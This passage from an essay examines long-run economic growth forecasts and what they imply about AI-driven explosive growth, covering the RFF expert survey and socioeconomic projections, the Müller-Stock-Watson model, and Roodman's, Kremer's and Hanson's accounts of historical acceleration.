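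The second reason is fair given the survey's original purpose, since a regulator who compares the costs and benefits of a fuel-economy standard assumes that a society will exist to receive the benefits. The third makes sense arithmetically, because in an equal-weighted pool of ten economists, one who sees a 10% chance of collapse before 2300 is enough to fill the lowest 1% of the combined distribution with collapse. The curve fitting could make this worse. The team fitted its curves to the logarithm of income, which falls without limit as income approaches zero, so one such percentile can stretch the whole curve.

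The first reason is less convincing. In the written questions, the team asked for an income level that the true value had a 1-in-100 chance of falling below, and did not tell respondents to assume that civilization survives. The economist who considered the end of civilization appears to have answered the question as worded.

Read literally, the two notes describe different economists, one whose answers the team excluded from the final survey and one who declined calibration. Rennert and colleagues say they included the economist who declined only in the equal-weighted combinations, because they had no score from which to calculate a weight. An economist excluded from the final survey couldn't also have remained in its equal-weighted forecast. But Rennert and colleagues never say that these were two people, and the notes may describe different stages of the work.

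How much the exclusion affected the main results depends on which economist was dropped. If it was the one without a score, or one of the three below the cut-off, the exclusion didn't change the performance-weighted forecast. If it was one of the six with weight, the exclusion probably narrowed the forecast, and the published weights can't all be the final ones, because they add up to 1 with that person included.

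In either case, the published distribution should be read as a forecast for a world in which civilization continues. Some researchers think advanced AI could enrich civilization or end it, and the lower end of the distribution, −0.6%, doesn't reflect the chance that it ends. The team dropped no one for being too optimistic, so the upper end has no such gap.

### What the forecast implies about AI

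Rapid technological progress was the most common reason the economists gave for high growth, so the forecast already includes AI to the extent that each economist had it in mind. Adding an AI boom to the panel's distribution would therefore count some of AI's effect twice. It is impossible to tell how much, because none of the calibration or final questions mentioned AI, and "technology" might have meant fusion power or gene editing to one economist and AI to another. By contrast, Karger and Kuusela (2026) directly address whether automation will change long-run growth in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

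The 99th percentile makes the RFF survey more useful here than its predecessor. A 90th or 95th percentile can miss a 2% chance of extraordinary growth, but the 99th must reflect it if the growth lasts long enough to affect the average. An average of 4.4% to 2300 would take 27 years of 30% growth, and an average of 5.1% would take about 35. The panel as a whole thus gave at most a 1% chance to 27 years of such growth and at most a 0.5% chance to 35 years.

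These limits apply to the weighted panel, not to each member. Expert 7, with a weight of 0.028, could have given growth above 4.4% a 35% chance without pushing the combined probability past 1%. Experts 3, 8 and 9 could have given it any probability, and Expert 1 could have given it at most about 3%. So one or two economists may have taken a long AI boom seriously, but most of the highly weighted ones cannot have.

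The horizon matters again for shorter booms. An economist who considered twenty years of 30% growth this century fairly likely could still give a 99th percentile below 4.4% for average growth to 2300, but would have to give one above 7% for average growth to 2100. Rennert and colleagues plot the individual answers on a chart whose scale ends at 6%. The answers for 2100 are therefore much better evidence about explosive growth than the more widely quoted ones for 2300.

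The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are also the most out of date. The panel finished its work in 2020, before the language models of the following years showed what AI could do. That progress mainly affects estimates of when AI might take over most human work. Whether this happens in 2035 or 2095 makes little difference to income in 2300, so an economist who already expected it at some point would have little reason to change that forecast. But the date makes an enormous difference to income in 2050 or 2100. An economist who in 2020 thought such AI was a century away, and now thinks it is ten years away, would have to redo both of those forecasts.

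Outsiders can't make this correction because they can't tell from the published percentiles what each economist assumed about AI. Asking the panel to separate out AI's effect afterwards might not work either, because many of them found they couldn't do this for climate change, a cause they had named themselves. It would be easier to ask from the start for two forecasts, one assuming that AI can do most human work by a given date and one assuming that it can't, and for the probability of each assumption.

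## Combining the survey with a statistical model of the past century

The RFF panel gave percentiles for one group of rich countries for four future years. Climate analysts need income for every country in every year, because the same rise in temperature does more damage in Bangladesh than in Norway. RFF's researchers projected each country's income with a statistical model of the past century, and used the panel's answers to set the probability of each future the model produced. The results are called the RFF Socioeconomic Projections (RFF-SPs). Using them to think about AI requires knowing how much of them comes from expert judgment and how much from extrapolating the twentieth century.

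### A shared path and 113 deviations

The model is the work of three econometricians. Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, describe the joint growth of 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. The details and figures below come from the working-paper version, *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019). Its central equation is

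yᵢₜ = fₜ + cᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is the logarithm of GDP per person in country i in year t, fₜ is a path that all countries share, and cᵢₜ is the country's distance from that path. Differences between logarithms correspond to ratios, so a country with c = −0.7 has about half the income of the shared path.

The shared path represents the frontier. Müller and colleagues forced it to follow the average of the OECD countries, weighted by population, for the years in which data exist. OECD income per person rose from about $4,600 in 1900 to $41,500 in 2017, in 2011 dollars. In each year the shared path grows by

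Δfₜ = mₜ + Δaₜ

where mₜ is an underlying growth rate that drifts slowly and Δaₜ is shorter-lived noise. The underlying rate can stay high or low for generations, but it tends to return to a fixed long-run mean.

Each country's distance from the shared path also tends to return to a common average, usually extremely slowly. Müller and colleagues measure the speed by a half-life, the time it takes for the correlation between a country's present and future distance to fall to one half. The median is 338 years for OECD countries and 211 for the rest. The half-life is about 70 years for Liberia, which has one of the most violent economic histories in the data, and 461 years for Australia. A country with a half-life of several centuries can look as if it will never catch up, even in a record as long as this one.

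The model also allows groups of countries to move together. Müller and colleagues estimated the groups from the data instead of choosing them in advance, and the results included recognizable ones, such as the former Soviet bloc and the Asian economies that grew rapidly between 1960 and 1990. Pooling the countries keeps the forecasts plausible. When the team forecast each country from its own record alone, they predicted that South Korea's income a century from now would be more than six times that of the United States.

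### Slow movements in a short record

A forecast for 2100 depends on changes that take decades, and 118 years of data contain few of them. Müller and colleagues therefore used a low-frequency method, as the 2018 survey paper had, and discarded fluctuations shorter than about fifteen years. For a country with a full record, they fitted the logarithm of income with a constant, a straight line and fifteen slow waves, which reduced 118 annual figures to 17 coefficients. The long slowdown in German growth and India's acceleration since the 1970s are still visible in these coefficients. Each coefficient is a kind of average over many years, so it is approximately normally distributed even if the annual figures are not. This makes the calculation manageable, although the model has more than 800 unknown parameters.

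The compression also shows how little evidence there is. The most important parameter for a long forecast is σₘ, the standard deviation of the underlying growth rate around its long-run mean. Müller and colleagues assumed that a departure from the mean has a half-life of 50 to 150 years, and a record of 118 years can contain only one or two of those. They had to supply a prior, a probability distribution representing their beliefs about σₘ before they looked at the data. Their prior ran from 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points, with a mean of 1.05. After they added the data, the median was 1.13 and the distribution had hardly changed. They acknowledge this and reran the model with other priors.

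| Prior for σₘ | Median frontier growth over 100 years, % a year | 67% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 1.97 | 1.34 to 2.64 |
| Baseline | 1.87 | 0.92 to 2.72 |
| One and a half times the baseline | 1.75 | 0.53 to 2.88 |

At the lower end of the baseline interval, frontier income multiplies by 2.5 in a century, and at the upper end by about 15. The model gives a 1-in-3 chance of an outcome outside that range. For the world, with countries weighted by their 2017 populations, the median growth rate is 2.04% a year and the 67% interval runs from 1.06% to 2.96%.

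The forecast of average growth over a century is still imprecise, even though the shorter-lived noise largely averages out. That noise has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, which falls to 0.33 points in a 100-year average and accounts for roughly an eighth of the forecast's variance. Nearly all the rest comes from drift in the underlying growth rate and uncertainty about the mean to which it returns. The 67% interval for that mean runs from 0.8% to 2.8%, and a longer horizon doesn't narrow it. Across all 113 countries, the average width of the 67% interval for growth shrinks only from 2.7 points over 50 years to 2.2 points over 100.

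Müller and colleagues tested the model by estimating it on data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and comparing its forecasts with what followed. The forecasts from 1977 were too optimistic about individual countries. Measured relative to the shared path, half the countries were in the lowest quarter of their forecast distributions after thirty years. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well. Frontier growth was below the forecast median in all six comparisons, between the 20th and 41st percentiles, but the comparisons overlap, so they are much weaker evidence than six independent tests would be. They are some evidence that the model's ranges suit a period of ordinary growth, but they don't test how it would do in a period when the character of growth changed.

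The model gives explosive growth a probability of practically zero because it assumes that the drift is normally distributed and modest in size. OECD growth averaged 1.2%, 2.0%, 2.9% and 1.4% a year in the four successive periods of about thirty years since 1900, and the prior for σₘ covers swings of that size. An underlying rate of 30% would be about 25 standard deviations above the long-run mean. Since the near-zero probability follows from the assumed distribution, it should not be counted as evidence from 113 countries.

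### How the experts' percentiles changed the forecast

Rennert and colleagues started with 2,000 simulated futures from the model, extended to 2300 and initially given equal probability. Each future contains a path for the frontier and for all 113 countries. The team limited the most extreme values but otherwise kept the paths unchanged, then adjusted the futures' probabilities until the weighted distribution of OECD income matched a target distribution for each benchmark year.

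The target combines the survey with the statistical model. The National Academies had recommended relying more on experts at longer horizons, so the team increased the survey's weight linearly from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200. This gives the following shares.

| Year | Weight on the survey | Weight on the statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0% | 100% |
| 2050 | 12% | 88% |
| 2100 | 41% | 59% |
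| 2200 and 2300 | 100% | 0% |

The RFF-SPs for 2100 thus depend more on the statistical model than on the ten economists. This matters for AI because, as the previous section argued, the panel's answers for 2100 are much better evidence about explosive growth than its answers for 2300. The survey itself is a better source for the 2100 answers, since the merged projections mix them with a model that excludes explosive growth by construction.

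The team found the new probabilities by iterative proportional fitting. In an invented example with six paths and two benchmark years, suppose the target is a 60% chance that growth averages less than 2% a year to 2100 and a 70% chance that it does to 2200. The six paths start with equal weights. Three average less than 2% to 2100 and three do to 2200, so both chances start at 50%.

| Path | Average growth to 2100 | Average growth to 2200 | Starting weight | After matching 2100 | After matching 2200 | Final weight |
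|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 0.9% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 24.5% |
| B | 1.5% | 1.4% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 24.5% |
| C | 1.8% | 2.3% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 11.0% |
| D | 2.4% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 17.5% | 21.0% |
| E | 2.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| F | 3.5% | 3.1% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 9.5% |

To match the 2100 target, the algorithm scales up the weights of paths A, B and C, which are slow to that date, until they total 60%, and scales down the others. It then does the same for 2200 with A, B and D, until their weights total 70%. This raises the total for A, B and C to about 65%, so the algorithm repeats both adjustments until the weights meet both targets. The final weights are as close to equal as the targets allow. Rennert and colleagues did this with 2,000 paths, several benchmark years, and a separate interval between each pair of neighboring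 percentiles.

Reweighting can only choose among paths that already exist. If the target in the example had included a 10% chance of growth above 4% to 2100, no reweighting could have matched it, because the fastest path averages 3.5%. The real set of 2,000 paths is much wider and includes some with average growth above 5% through 2300, so it can represent very high incomes. But the model almost never produces a burst of extreme growth followed by a return to normal. If an economist on the panel had such a burst in mind when naming a high income for 2200, it entered the RFF-SPs as a little extra weight on paths that grow quickly and steadily for 180 years. This makes little difference to climate damage in 2200, since income is the same, but it loses information about when growth accelerates and how sharply.

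The panel's combined forecast had a lower median than the model's and a narrower range in all four survey years, so combining the two shifted probability away from fast growth and from both extremes. This also changed forecasts for countries the economists had not discussed. Futures with slow frontier growth usually have slow growth in Nigeria too, so when the team gave those futures more weight, Nigeria's forecast fell along with the OECD's.

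The model lacks 71 countries, which together produce about 3% of world output, so Rennert and colleagues then gave each the growth path of a nearby country with a similar income. They drew 10,000 combinations of these growth paths and separate population forecasts. The population forecasts for 2300 have a median of 7.5 billion people and a 90% interval of 2.8 billion to 20.5 billion. They gave each combination a path of greenhouse gas emissions from another panel of ten experts, who had stated how emissions would depend on economic growth.

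### Limits on extreme growth

Some of the model's simulated futures were so extreme that Rennert and colleagues restricted them. Their appendix explains that, for every horizon from 1 to 150 years, they looked up the fastest and slowest average growth that any country in the Maddison Project's data had recorded over a period of that length. The record high over 50 years is 7.0% a year, in Equatorial Guinea from 1958 to 2008, and the record low is −2.4%, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1954 to 2004.

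Few countries have data for much longer periods, so the team added a second pair of limits from the survey. These were −0.88% and +5.1% a year, the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the panel's forecast to 2300. At each horizon, the team applied whichever limit was looser. The ceiling is therefore 7.0% over 50 years but the survey's 5.1% over 100, because no country has sustained growth above 3% for a century. The main paper describes omitting the extreme projections, but the more specific appendix describes setting any value beyond a limit equal to that limit. Under the appendix's method, a very fast growth path stays in the set, with its growth capped at the ceiling.

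The ceilings on growth over 50 and 100 years are high enough to allow a decade of explosive growth. Growth of 7.0% for 50 years multiplies income by 29, which leaves room for about ten years of 30% growth if the other forty years grow at 2%. The 100-year ceiling allows income to multiply by 145, which leaves room for about twelve such years. Limits at shorter horizons might rule out a burst that came early. The RFF-SPs exclude such decades because the model itself allows only a narrow range for the underlying growth rate.

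Rennert and colleagues defend the limits by calculating that growth of 5% a year from 2021 to 2300 would multiply income by more than 800,000 and bring average world income above $10 billion per person. This is correct, since 1.05 to the power of 279 is about 816,000, and any starting income above roughly $12,300 would then exceed $10 billion. They are also right that a decline of 1% a year would reduce income by more than 90%, as about 6% of today's income would remain. But their ceiling for the longest horizons is 5.1% a year, which would multiply income by more than a million over the same period, so it still allows the 5% growth they give as an example of an implausible future.

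They also appeal to history, since no country has grown or shrunk at such rates for so long. This is a reasonable argument about growth from familiar causes, but it is weak evidence against faster growth from a new technology. An analyst who calculated the same 50-year ceiling in 1958 would have put it below 7.0%, and Equatorial Guinea, helped by oil, would later have exceeded it. A similar ceiling calculated in 1820 would probably have excluded the growth of Western Europe and the United States over the following century. An event's absence from a long record is evidence against it only to the extent that its causes were present, and machines that can do most human work did not exist at any point in this record.

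A better defense of the limits is that the extreme paths come from the distributions that Müller and colleagues built into the model. Rennert and colleagues give this explanation, and the working paper supports it. The data barely constrain σₘ, and the prior for the long-run mean is flat, so a few of the 2,000 simulations will combine a high mean with a long upward drift. No invention or other event causes such a path, so cutting it off removes no information about AI. The cuts also changed less than 1% of the values for individual countries and years in each tail, and Rennert and colleagues consulted James Stock, one of the model's three creators, before making them.

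This defense weakens the projections as evidence about AI. If the model's probability for 6% growth over three centuries reflects its assumptions rather than its data, so does its probability for 30% growth over ten years, and we can't dismiss the first for that reason while still citing the second as a finding.

The upper tail also hardly affects the social cost of carbon, which gave Rennert and colleagues a further reason not to worry about it. They calculated illustrative values with the full set of projections, then again without the 1% of futures with the highest world income per person in 2300 and the 1% with the lowest.

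| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon, all futures | Without the richest and poorest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Varies with growth, starting near 3% | $61.4 | $60.6 |
| Varies with growth, starting near 2% | $168.4 | $167.9 |
| Fixed at 3% | $194 | $96 |
| Fixed at 2% | $1,557 | $450 |

With a fixed discount rate of 2%, about 70% of the total comes from the discarded 2% of futures, and nearly all of that from the very rich ones, where a given percentage loss from warming is an enormous sum. Ramsey's formula discounts losses in rich futures more heavily, by enough to outweigh their size, so slow growth matters more than fast growth. In the team's version for a rate that starts near 2%, η is 1.24, and a loss of 1% of income in 2300 counts for only about 13% as much in a world that has grown 4% a year as in one that has grown 1% a year. The team's handling of the upper tail was adequate for its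 purpose, which did not include estimating the chance of a technological transformation.

### What the discussants said

The team presented the projections at a Brookings Institution conference in September 2021, and Brookings published the paper with comments from two economists. Michael Greenstone, who had helped lead the US working group that set the first official social cost of carbon, called the projections the paper's main contribution but doubted the value of the survey behind them. He argued that little disciplines the answers experts give in a two-hour interview, on a subject outside the core of many respondents' research. They face no penalty for being wrong, and nothing ensures that their answers are consistent with one another. He also thought the experts' reputations gave the results unwarranted credibility. He considered good statistical projections, by contrast, to be "disciplined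 in transparent ways".

The criticism of the incentives is fair, but the survey was more disciplined than Greenstone's description suggests, because the team scored the economists on questions with known answers and gave three of them no weight. The statistical model also relies on expert judgment, so it differs less from the survey than it appears to. The width of its 100-year interval depends heavily on a prior for σₘ that its creators say seems reasonable to them, though they grant that others might choose differently. That judgment came from three people rather than ten, without any calibration questions. The model's advantage, as Greenstone says, is that anybody can see the assumption, change it and rerun the model, which isn't possible with an economist's unexplained 99th percentile.

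Greenstone also examined the emissions paths and found surprises in the tails. In 4% of the 10,000 futures, people remove more carbon dioxide from the air by 2300 than humanity has emitted since 1850, using technologies that barely exist now. In almost 72%, the world still hasn't reached net-zero emissions by then. Greenstone asked other researchers to examine these figures and compare them with purely statistical projections, but did not conclude that they were wrong. The emissions panel could give weight to a technology with no historical record because the team built the emissions paths directly from the experts' percentiles. In the growth forecast, by contrast, the experts' views could affect the results only through paths simulated from the record since 1900.

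Mar Reguant, the other discussant, made the more basic objection that experts on growth and emissions were forecasting something no one has observed. Reguant accepted that asking them might still be the best available strategy and an improvement on scenarios. But separate panels on growth and emissions can hold incompatible beliefs. Many of the growth economists linked high growth with lower emissions, while the emissions experts linked it with higher emissions, at least until 2050. The RFF-SPs combine the two sets of answers without resolving the conflict. The effect of an AI boom on emissions would depend on which panel is right.

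Reguant described the growth beliefs as a fairly symmetric bell curve centered around 2% a year, which is too high for the finished projections, whose median is 0.88%. Someone who gives AI a small chance of transforming the economy should have a lopsided distribution, with a long, thin upper tail. The near symmetry is consistent with the panel's 99th percentile, which left little room for a long AI boom.

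In the *General Discussion* (2021) that followed, Michael Kiley observed that the growth paths were generally fairly stable over the long run, despite wide uncertainty about their level, and suggested that warming could cause economic disasters that such paths miss. The printed comments do not mention AI, but Kiley's point also applies to it, because stable paths leave out sudden accelerations as well as sudden collapses.

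### Use by governments

By 2017, according to Greenstone, US agencies had used the social cost of carbon to analyze more than eighty regulations, whose gross benefits totaled more than $1 trillion. The first Trump administration cut the figure from about $50 a ton to between $1 and $8, mainly by counting only damage within the United States and raising the discount rate. The Biden administration restored the earlier value of $51 as a stopgap. In March 2022, that value still depended on the five old scenarios.

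The RFF-SPs entered official use in late 2023, when the Environmental Protection Agency used their population, income and emissions paths in its report on the social cost of greenhouse gases. The report's central value was $190 a ton. The growth projections explain only part of the increase from earlier values, because the agency also used a lower discount rate and newer estimates of climate damage. Canada's environment ministry had already based its own new values on a draft of the report.

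In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the federal working group on the social cost of carbon and withdrew its estimates. That May the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except where a law plainly requires it. As of December 2026, with the same administration still in office, the projections play little part in new federal rules.

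## Extrapolating from ten thousand years of world output

The RFF panel and the statistical model behind the RFF-SPs both worked from about a century of growth. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), David Roodman, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single equation to gross world product since 10,000 BCE. If the equation kept holding, world output would become infinite in about 2047. Roodman doesn't expect that to happen, but the fit is good enough to need an explanation.

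### The data and the equation

The series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Roodman explains in a less technical companion piece, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), that the starting value is 4 million people times $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. The series has about three dozen observations, with a gap of 5,000 years between the first two and nine years between the last two.

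Most of the early population figures come from a 1978 historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison supplies income per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. Roodman filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. This assumption fails for the Black Death, because the series shows world income per person falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague. Such errors matter little for total output, because most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800 and the early figures are mainly population estimates.

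Roodman's basic equation makes the growth rate of output Y depend on its level:

growth rate = aY^b, or dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

The growth rate is constant if b is 0 and rises as the economy gets larger if b is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The equation is a straight line on a suitably scaled graph, and the data lie so close to it that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from the line.

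### Why output becomes infinite

To solve the equation, move everything containing Y to one side:

Y^−(1+b) dY = a dt

Integrating from today, when output is Y₀, to a time t years later gives

Y₀^−b − Y^−b = abt

and therefore

Y = (Y₀^−b − abt)^(−1/b)

The expression in brackets falls at a constant speed and reaches zero after 1/(abY₀^b) years. Since it has a negative exponent, Y is infinite at that moment. Today's growth rate, g₀, equals aY₀^b, so the waiting time is simply

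t* = 1/(b × g₀)

Suppose b is 0.5 and the economy is growing 4% a year. Then t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.04), or 50 years.

| Years from now | Output, as a multiple of today's | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% |
| 25 | 4 | 8% |
| 37.5 | 16 | 16% |
| 43.75 | 64 | 32% |
| 49 | 2,500 | 200% |
| 50 | infinite | infinite |

Output takes 14.6 years to double, then 10.4, then 7.3, with each doubling taking 29% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only 50 years in total, at which point output becomes infinite. With constant 4% growth, output would be about seven times as large after 50 years and would never become infinite. Any positive b makes output infinite in finite time, though a smaller b makes this happen later.

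The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to world population in 1960. They gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date when population would become infinite, apparently as a joke. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

Roodman treats the equation's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it has left the range in which it works. Real inventions take time to spread, and production needs energy and materials. In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, and output shot upward and then collapsed. So a model can produce explosive growth without infinite output. The impossibility of infinite output is a good objection to the equation's projections for the last few years, but it doesn't rule out a large acceleration before them.

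### Adding randomness

The equation describes one smooth history. To get a distribution, Roodman added a random shock at every moment, using mathematics that financial economists developed for pricing options. The full model is

dY = (aY^(1+b) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+b)) dW

where dW is the random shock, σ sets its typical size, and δ allows for slow decay, such as the loss of knowledge. A shock has lasting effects because growth depends on the level of output. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early invention speeds it up. Roodman simulated twenty histories from 10,000 BCE. In one of them output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE.

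When the model starts from actual output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043. The formula without randomness gives nearly the same date, since growth reaches 30% about six years before output becomes infinite.

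The fitted model puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the explosion possible rather than inevitable. This figure reflects the equation more than the world. The equation doesn't let growth settle at a steady rate, and by 2019 output is far too large for ordinary shocks to reverse its rise. The form of the 118-year model, also chosen before the data came in, rules out explosive growth in much the same way. Roodman chose the form of the random term partly because it makes the equation solvable, and acknowledges that this may misstate how random history has been.

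### More people, more ideas

To explain why a larger economy should grow faster, Roodman built on *Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993). Inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

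Kremer combined this with the view of Thomas Malthus that technology limits population. Let A be the level of technology, p the population, and output A × p^α on a fixed amount of land, where α is below 1 because each additional worker adds less than the one before. When an invention raises income per person, more children survive, and population grows until income is back where it started. This requires population to grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If each person contributes c to the growth rate of technology, then

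growth of technology = c × p

growth of population = c × p / (1 − α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which corresponds to b = 1. More people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output supports more people.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. The relationship also held in the data after 200 BCE alone. In a separate test on societies that had no contact with one another, those with more land, and therefore more people at the start, developed technology faster. A general speeding-up of history over time can't explain this difference between societies.

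The loop depends on higher income leading to more people, and at some point higher income stopped having that effect. In Kremer's fuller model, technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so income per person rises, and above a certain income parents have fewer children. Davidson dates the change in the leading economies to about 1880 and argues that it explains why their growth stopped accelerating soon afterward. The change came later for the world as a whole, since population growth kept rising until the 1960s. Births per woman worldwide fell by half, from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

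Roodman's equation leaves out this break. Because it has only one variable, extra output has the same effect on growth whether a society turns it into more children or higher incomes. Projecting it forward therefore assumes that something, perhaps AI, will speed up economic growth as population growth used to.

### Separate eras instead of one curve

The economist Robin Hanson explained the acceleration differently in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He proposed that the growth rate was roughly constant within each era and jumped when a new way of life took over. The figures below come from a May 2000 revision of the paper.

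| Era | Time for output to double | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each new part of the economy starts small and grows at its own pace until it dominates. Farming replaced hunting abruptly because both needed the same land and labor. Industry took over gradually, which is why Hanson's fit puts the midpoint of that change as late as 2020. The fit had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a simple accelerating curve that reached infinity in 2004. Some of the improvement comes from Hanson's formula having more adjustable parameters.

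A model that divides history into separate eras can also predict much faster growth. Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another era brought a similar jump, output would double every one to two weeks. Hanson later estimated in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the change would come within a century or so and that output would then double in a month or less.

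This forecast rests on two transitions, or three if, like Hanson, one counts the evolution of animal brains as an earlier era. The timing is especially weak. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson published the estimate. The formula also overestimates recent growth. It has farming and industry contributing equally in 2020, which puts growth halfway between their rates, at about 5.5% a year. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which takes growth of 3.7% a year.

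### Are the old figures good enough?

Both accounts depend on numbers nobody recorded at the time. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined them, along with archaeological data that economists had apparently not used. He accepted that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but found very little evidence that this rise continued an older trend. A one-time change from slow to fast growth explained the data at least as well.

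Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Other series offer little independent confirmation. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that several well-known population series mostly recombine the same six datasets. Brad DeLong, who compiled one of the standard series of world output, argues in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that agreement between estimates doesn't make them correct.

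An error in a single population estimate could account for the acceleration in growth in Kremer's table. In the table, world population is 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% after it. If the true figure for the year 1 was 231 million, growth was the same in both periods. That figure is 36% higher than Kremer's, which is within the uncertainty range of 75% either way that Roodman uses for that date.

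Kremer argued that random errors in the data should hide a link between population and growth rather than create it. He added that the atlas seemed to picture population as rising in steps after major inventions, so its compilers had no reason to invent a smooth acceleration. These are fair answers to a charge of bias, but they don't make up for information the figures lack. When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700, the range for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. A b of zero would mean constant growth, and Roodman's own estimate for population is about 0.5, so data from before 1700 can hardly distinguish the two.

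In comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use, but regarded them as only one part of the evidence. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and more gradually than a switch between two constant rates would suggest. Christiano also thought that one noisy curve deserved more credence than three separate eras because it was a simpler explanation.

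Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would look gradual too, and that potatoes and corn from the Americas had given Old World populations a boost unlikely to recur. Farming and industrial societies also differed in their energy sources, transport, education and institutions. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel thought the causes were probably linked, but conceded that no explanation of how was fully satisfying.

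Roodman's main complaint in reply was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, when any b above 0 leads to infinite output. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over, but noted that Hanson's eras would also lead to infinite output if they kept arriving. So the case for a one-time change depends on a reason to think there won't be another, which the old data can't provide.

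Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. For the period before 1500, the fit is better described as ambiguous than as reasonable.

### The choice of starting date

Christiano had earlier listed how long each doubling of world output took, in a post called *Hyperbolic growth* that used DeLong's estimates.

| Doubling completed in | Years it took |
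|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

Over the whole list, the doubling time falls from 1,000 years to about 20. The doublings completed from 1960 onward took 20, 15 and 20 years, and the doubling from 2000 to 2019 in Roodman's series took 19, which looks like steady growth. The forecasts also depend on the period covered, since the one based on 118 years of data centers on growth of about 2% a year and the one based on 12,000 years has output becoming infinite.

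Starting the series even earlier changes the forecast surprisingly little. When Roodman started it at 1 million BCE, the median date for infinite output was 2041 or 2060, depending on how many observations after 1950 the fit included. Raising or lowering all the old figures in proportion to their uncertainty moved the preferred date only to 2043 or 2050. This test moves every old figure in the same direction, so it doesn't cover an error in a single year such as the year 1. The date depends mainly on whether the series includes the centuries before industrialization at all. Garfinkel's criticism therefore weakens the forecast's date less than it weakens the claim that acceleration is a permanent feature of history.

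Statistics alone can't settle how far back the data should go, because the choice depends on what one thinks causes growth. If falling birth rates permanently ended the old feedback, the data before 1880 describe a different kind of economy and deserve little weight. If the steady growth since then is only a pause in acceleration, leaving out the earlier data removes the evidence that pauses end. Davidson suggests relying on the recent record for near-term forecasts, since it is more relevant and better measured, and giving the long record more weight for longer-term ones. That is reasonable as long as the old feedback could plausibly return within the forecast period.

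### How much the recent misses count

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and checking where the next observation fell in the predicted distribution. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and every observation since 1990 has been low in the distribution. If the model were right, the observations would be scattered evenly, without long runs on one side. Instead, output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicted from earlier data, and more slowly in recent decades.

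Recent growth has been slower than Roodman's equation predicts. If output is to become infinite in 2047, 28 years after 2019, and b is 0.55, the formula for the waiting time implies that growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5%. Average growth since 2000 was 3.7%. Putting that figure into the formula gives a wait of 50 years and moves the date to about 2069. The dates differ because Roodman's equation predicts growth from the size of the economy alone and ignores how fast the economy has recently grown. On the path to 2047, growth should have reached almost 9% by 2026, about three times the recent pace.

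The predicted date has also moved later. With data up to 2000, Roodman's preferred series implied infinite output in 2031, 31 years away. Extending the data to 2019 moved the date to 2047, which was still 28 years away.

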